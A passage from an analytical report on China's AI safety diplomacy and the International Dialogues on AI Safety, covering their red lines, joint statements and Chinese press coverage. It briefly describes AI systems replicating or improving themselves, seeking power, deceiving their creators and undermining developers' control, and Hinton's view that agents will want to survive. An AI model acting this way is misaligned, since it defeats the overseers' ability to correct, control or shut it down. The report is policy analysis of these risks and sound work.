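Statements that Chinese leaders addressed to their own officials are the best evidence of concern, because the leaders had no foreign audience to impress. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) cites the decision of the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which sets long-term economic and social policy. The decision called for oversight of AI safety and linked this to public and national security. A study guide to the decision, which Xi helped edit, repeated the link. Singer also notes that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent loss of human control. The plenum decision is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because *anquan*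 means both "safety" and "security", and a party that ties AI *anquan* to public security may be worried about political unrest as well as losing control of AI.

The concern also seems to predate the British invitation. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it selected favourable statements.

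China's handling of the Initiative is good evidence for the other explanation. On the day of Xi's speech, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the Initiative "drew up blueprints" for international rule-making, according to the Xinhua report in China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023). Five days later, China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records. In the week of the Bletchley summit, Gao Lin, head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed using the Initiative to guide technical standards and promoting it at major events, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Two years later, China submitted the same text to another UN body, as UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026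 priority theme* (2025) shows.

In Henshall's article, Drexel suggested that joining safety talks could at least give China more time to work on its own AI. He said American diplomats often complain that China subordinates common problems such as climate change to its rivalry with the United States. Robert Trager of Oxford University was more hopeful. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even though they did not have good relations.

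The two explanations are compatible, and one person can hold both positions, as Zeng Yi does. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. After Bletchley, Zeng told the *Global Times* that the next summit should invite at least 40 countries and that the UN was the most suitable place for global AI governance, which is also the Initiative's position. Drexel described a hypothetical case in which the two motives would fully coincide. If China's leaders decided that chip controls had put American AI out of reach, they might push for strict safety rules to slow it down.

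Signing the Declaration required China to give up almost nothing, so the signature can't settle whether China is concerned about AI's risks. The Initiative reads mostly like a bid for influence, given how much of it concerns sovereignty, supply chains and equal rights to AI. The later party documents are harder to explain as a bid for influence. A rule that held back a Chinese laboratory's most capable model because of what it could do, at some cost to the company, would be better evidence of concern.

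### From principles to an organisation

China's proposals became more concrete in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Premier Li gave the opening remarks and called for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". On the first day, the foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for a "widely recognized safety governance framework". China also proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

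The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, was established a year later. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, gathered comments from China specialists in its *Forum* after the July 2026 conference. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the organisation a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. She thinks China's earlier attempts at such organisations haven't been very successful, but that this offer is more attractive to countries that can't afford the best American models. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, doubts that China would put its promises of diversity ahead of its politics. She thinks Beijing would be unlikely to support Taiwan's effort to build its own language model, for example.

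On 17 July 2026, Xi spoke at the conference in person for the first time. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", a phrase almost identical to one in the 2023 Initiative. He also called for constantly improving measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Chinese policymakers had long called for AI to be "controllable" (可控), but that word can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is harder to read in those ways.

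Arcesati still isn't sure that Xi means the same thing by human control as AI safety researchers do. In an essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech, human control included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, gives more weight to where safety appeared in the speech. Chinese leaders used to mention it near the end, if at all, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu thinks severe risks seemed remote while Chinese models lagged, and matter more to Beijing now that those models are close to the best. But Lu says China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Schaefer expects more testing before release, although Xi also restated China's commitment to open-source AI.

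The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model during the same conference. Jiqizhixin usually covers product launches, so its reports from Shanghai may be a better place to look for its treatment of AI diplomacy than anything it published about Bletchley.

Direct talks with the United States have moved more slowly. In 2024 both governments indicated that a second round of their AI dialogue was likely, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. That November Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, a commitment that is narrow but more specific than anything in the Initiative or the Declaration. In July 2026 Lu described a bilateral AI dialogue as "still taking shape" and safety as one of the few subjects on which the two countries' interests might overlap.

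## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists have held talks on AI risk since October 2023, separately from diplomacy between governments. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) that month. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Zhang is a former president of Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

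The format has hardly changed. Scientists and governance specialists meet for a few days, discuss research and regulation, and sign a joint statement that does not bind any government. Not everyone signs; Tsinghua AIR attributes the first statement to "some" of the more than 20 participants. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings so far.

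| Meeting | Dates | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
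| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

Searches found no Jiqizhixin articles on the Ditchley, Beijing, Shanghai or London meetings, and its coverage of the Venice meeting is also unknown. No available source shows whether Jiqizhixin named the Chinese signatories, listed the red lines or quoted a sceptic.

### Ditchley and the Beijing red lines

CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, released the Ditchley statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. The signatories warned that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". They asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and make developers of the most advanced models submit to independent audits. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

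The Ditchley signatories' proposal for registering models is similar enough to China's filing system to be confused with it. But China requires filing for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion, whereas the signatories wanted registration to depend on a model's capabilities and to cover its creation as well as its sale or use. A laboratory running a very capable model in-house would have to register it under their proposal but not under the Interim Measures.

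The 19 signatories of CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) include four people at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of BAAI. The signatories also proposed "red lines", meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The statement didn't specify the lines.

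The Beijing meeting supplied them. According to the organisers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists called for a ban on developing AI systems that can do any of the following:

1. Replicate autonomously. Switching off one machine wouldn't stop a system that had copied itself to others.
2. Improve autonomously. Safety tests on the original system might not hold for a version it had built itself.
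3. Seek power, for instance by acquiring money, computing capacity or influence that its task doesn't require.
4. Deceive their creators. A system that could do this might also hide the fact that it had crossed another line.
5. Enable people to build weapons of mass destruction.
6. Enable people to conduct cyberattacks.

The release lists all six in one sentence, and the explanations here are only brief notes on its wording. The wording is strict because it bans abilities, so a model that could copy itself would cross the line even if it had never done so. It also leaves unclear how much ability is too much, since almost any good programming assistant is of some use to a hacker.

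On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The release reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but doesn't name them or mention any promise.

### Enforcement in Venice, control in Shanghai

The Venice meeting was about how to enforce the red lines, according to its English release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The scientists proposed that each country set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure every country adopted some basic measures, such as registering models and agreeing on warning signs that would trigger action. Countries could enforce the standards on one another by making access to their markets conditional on compliance.

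The statement that Safe AI Forum issued describes testing as giving only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Once a model's abilities passed an early-warning threshold, its developer would also have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already submit safety cases. Nobody in 2024 knew how to write a convincing one for a highly capable language model, which is presumably why the scientists also asked for a large international research fund.

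Part of that fund would go towards verification. A government that promises to limit a training run has to be able to show, without revealing its secrets, that it has kept the promise. The scientists suggested independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. Verification was the most practical part of the Venice statement, because a treaty between rivals is unlikely to last if they can't check on each other.

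By the 2025 Shanghai meeting, the scientists were more worried about AI systems working against their developers. In their statement, on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, they claimed that some systems already undermine their developers' efforts to control them. This was a stronger claim than the Ditchley warning that future systems "may escape human control altogether". The claim doesn't mean that any system had escaped, because a model can deceive its developers in a test and still be easy to switch off.

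### The London warning

The London statement is mostly about people misusing AI. In April 2026 the signatories warned that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" (criminal groups, terrorists and lone individuals) would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They thought some damage was already likely. They wrote that leading AI systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

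The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. In two years, the best models had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. By mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The signatories wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, and officials to have early access to models that might help people make dangerous pathogens.

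The London statement is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If leading models can carry out cyberattacks, they cross the sixth Beijing red line, at least as the release words it. The Ditchley signatories wanted every copy of such a model shut down. The London signatories instead asked for identity checks on users, early access for defenders, and a legal agreement on when to test a model and delay its release. They may have decided that shutting such models down was no longer realistic, but they didn't explain the change.

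The signatories' position on open models was more awkward for the Chinese participants. They thought delays were "particularly important" for open releases, which are irreversible. They also recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from open models' training data, though they didn't think that would be enough in the long run. Chinese officials have repeatedly defended open release, so the Tsinghua scientists who signed were asking for limits on something their government promotes. This was probably the most newsworthy part of the statement for Jiqizhixin's readers, some of whom build open models.

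### Telling a reprint from a report

The organisers supply each statement in Chinese and English, and the versions on Tsinghua's site differ slightly, so an article's wording can show whether its writer copied the official Chinese or translated the English. The differences below come from the Ditchley and Venice texts already described and from Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which prints the London statement in both languages.

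| Statement | English | Official Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | AI safety is a "global public good" | AI safety is a global "common interest" (共同利益) |
| Ditchley | Developers should satisfy regulators that their systems won't cross red lines | Developers must prove this to obtain regulators' approval (批准) |
| Venice | Many experts expect human-level AI "imminently" | Many expect it sooner (更快) than the coming decades |
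| London | Trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命) are at stake |
| London | Non-state actors are non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI | Non-state actors are those acting without a government's authorisation |

The London figures are the best test of whether an article relied on the Chinese text, because they look like a translator's slip that a journalist working from the English would be unlikely to make. The difference between the Ditchley texts matters more for policy, because the Chinese reads like a demand for licensing, while the English allows for something looser.

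Tsinghua's summaries also contain wording that could suggest an article copied them. The London notice says attackers 有望 ("have good prospects of") acquiring state-level methods, a phrase that Chinese writers normally use for good news. The phrase doesn't appear in the statement, so an article that repeated it would probably have copied the notice. Tsinghua AIR's English-language *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) calls the Beijing meeting a dialogue on "AI security" and translates BAAI's Chinese name literally as the "Institute of Wisdom".

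Huanqiu, the *Global Times* site, covered the Shanghai dialogue in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025), which carries a reporter's name and a copyright notice but reads much like a press release. It names the hosts and gives the prizes and titles of the famous participants. Yao is the only scientist from a Chinese institution whom it names, and it quotes no sceptic. The reporter did add a comparison with the Beijing meeting, describing its statement as an attempt to put a 紧箍咒, the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband, on AI, but the article doesn't list the red lines.

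Jiqizhixin also describes the Shanghai statement as the "first" to call on governments and researchers to ensure that advanced AI is aligned and under human control, but the Ditchley signatories had asked for both in 2023.

### The consensus paper and the conferences

Many of the same ideas appeared in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper that 24 experts published in October 2023. TIME reported that they wanted large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safe and ethical use. In May 2024, *Science* published a version by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, now with 25 authors, titled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It has 232 citations in Scopus, an academic database.

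Searches found no Jiqizhixin article on the paper. Tsinghua's school of public policy published a full Chinese translation within a week of the paper's appearance in *Science*. The introduction to Tsinghua SPPM's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) names three Tsinghua authors, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the governance scholar Xue Lan, but not Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai who was also an author. An outlet that named only the three Tsinghua authors may well have worked from Tsinghua's page.

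Some of these scientists also speak at the World AI Conference, which has a larger audience. At the 2024 conference, Concordia AI hosted a forum on frontier AI safety, where Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the speakers. In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. He argued that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, Jin and Qian (2025) reported in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* for the Shanghai business outlet Yicai. This is the usual reasoning behind the red line on seeking power, since staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Searches found no Jiqizhixin reports on the 2025 safety sessions, and its coverage of BAAI's own conference is also unknown.

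A Chinese headline about scientists agreeing on AI may have nothing to do with red lines. In October 2026, for example, the International Science Council's meeting in Beijing produced a declaration calling for responsible AI to help meet global challenges. China News Service tagged it with research, knowledge and climate change.

### Do the meetings change anything?

A sceptic could say that IDAIS gathers people who already agree, has them sign a warning they have signed before, and changes nothing. A good deal of evidence supports this. Six of the 19 Ditchley signatories also co-wrote the *Science* paper. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, prominent critics of such warnings in 2023, didn't sign at Ditchley. Successive statements repeat the demands for audits, thresholds and testing, while the request for money has become vaguer: a third of developers' research budgets at Ditchley, a "significant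 fraction" of global spending in Venice, and no figure in London.

Governments haven't built what the scientists asked for either. Two years after Venice, about 400 researchers were still calling for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Agreement among scientists also does little about the main obstacle, which is that the United States and China each see the other as the problem, according to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

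The charge of repetition is only partly fair. The red lines, the verification plan and the one-year warning were new when the scientists introduced them. The warning is also a prediction that people can check in April 2027, which is unusual for a joint statement.

Defenders of the meetings reply that governments pick up the terms and contacts later, when they are ready to negotiate. The Beijing signatories credited scientific and governmental coordination during the Cold War with helping to avert "thermonuclear catastrophe", in a passage quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons. It credits the conferences, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, with contributing to several arms control treaties. *Noema*'s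 publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so the magazine isn't a neutral source. Pugwash was also slow, as it began in 1957, eleven years before the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

The scientists' contacts are fairly well documented. Besides the officials in Beijing, they have met Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the chair of the European committee on AI standards. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, took part in the Beijing and Venice meetings. The Shanghai signatories included Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records that the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton while the Shanghai meeting was under way. People who advise or run parts of the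 Chinese state have clearly heard the scientists' argument in person.

Showing that governments took their terms from the scientists is much harder. China's demand for human control can't have come from IDAIS, because Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on the day the Ditchley meeting opened, and China's UN ambassador had warned of runaway AI three months earlier. Xi's mention of "loss of control" (失控) in July 2026 could have come from IDAIS, since the Chinese text of the Venice statement used the same word in 2024, but many other people had used it too.

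The closest match is on incident reporting. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The Venice statement had recommended incident reporting between national authorities two years earlier. No available source connects the two, and the proposal may have come from elsewhere. R. David Edelman, an American featured in Brookings' *From Geneva*, has seven years' experience of a separate unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Governments may also have their own reasons to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

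If a negotiator said the incident proposal came from IDAIS, that would be strong evidence of influence, comparable to the advisers' testimony about the clause on delivery riders.
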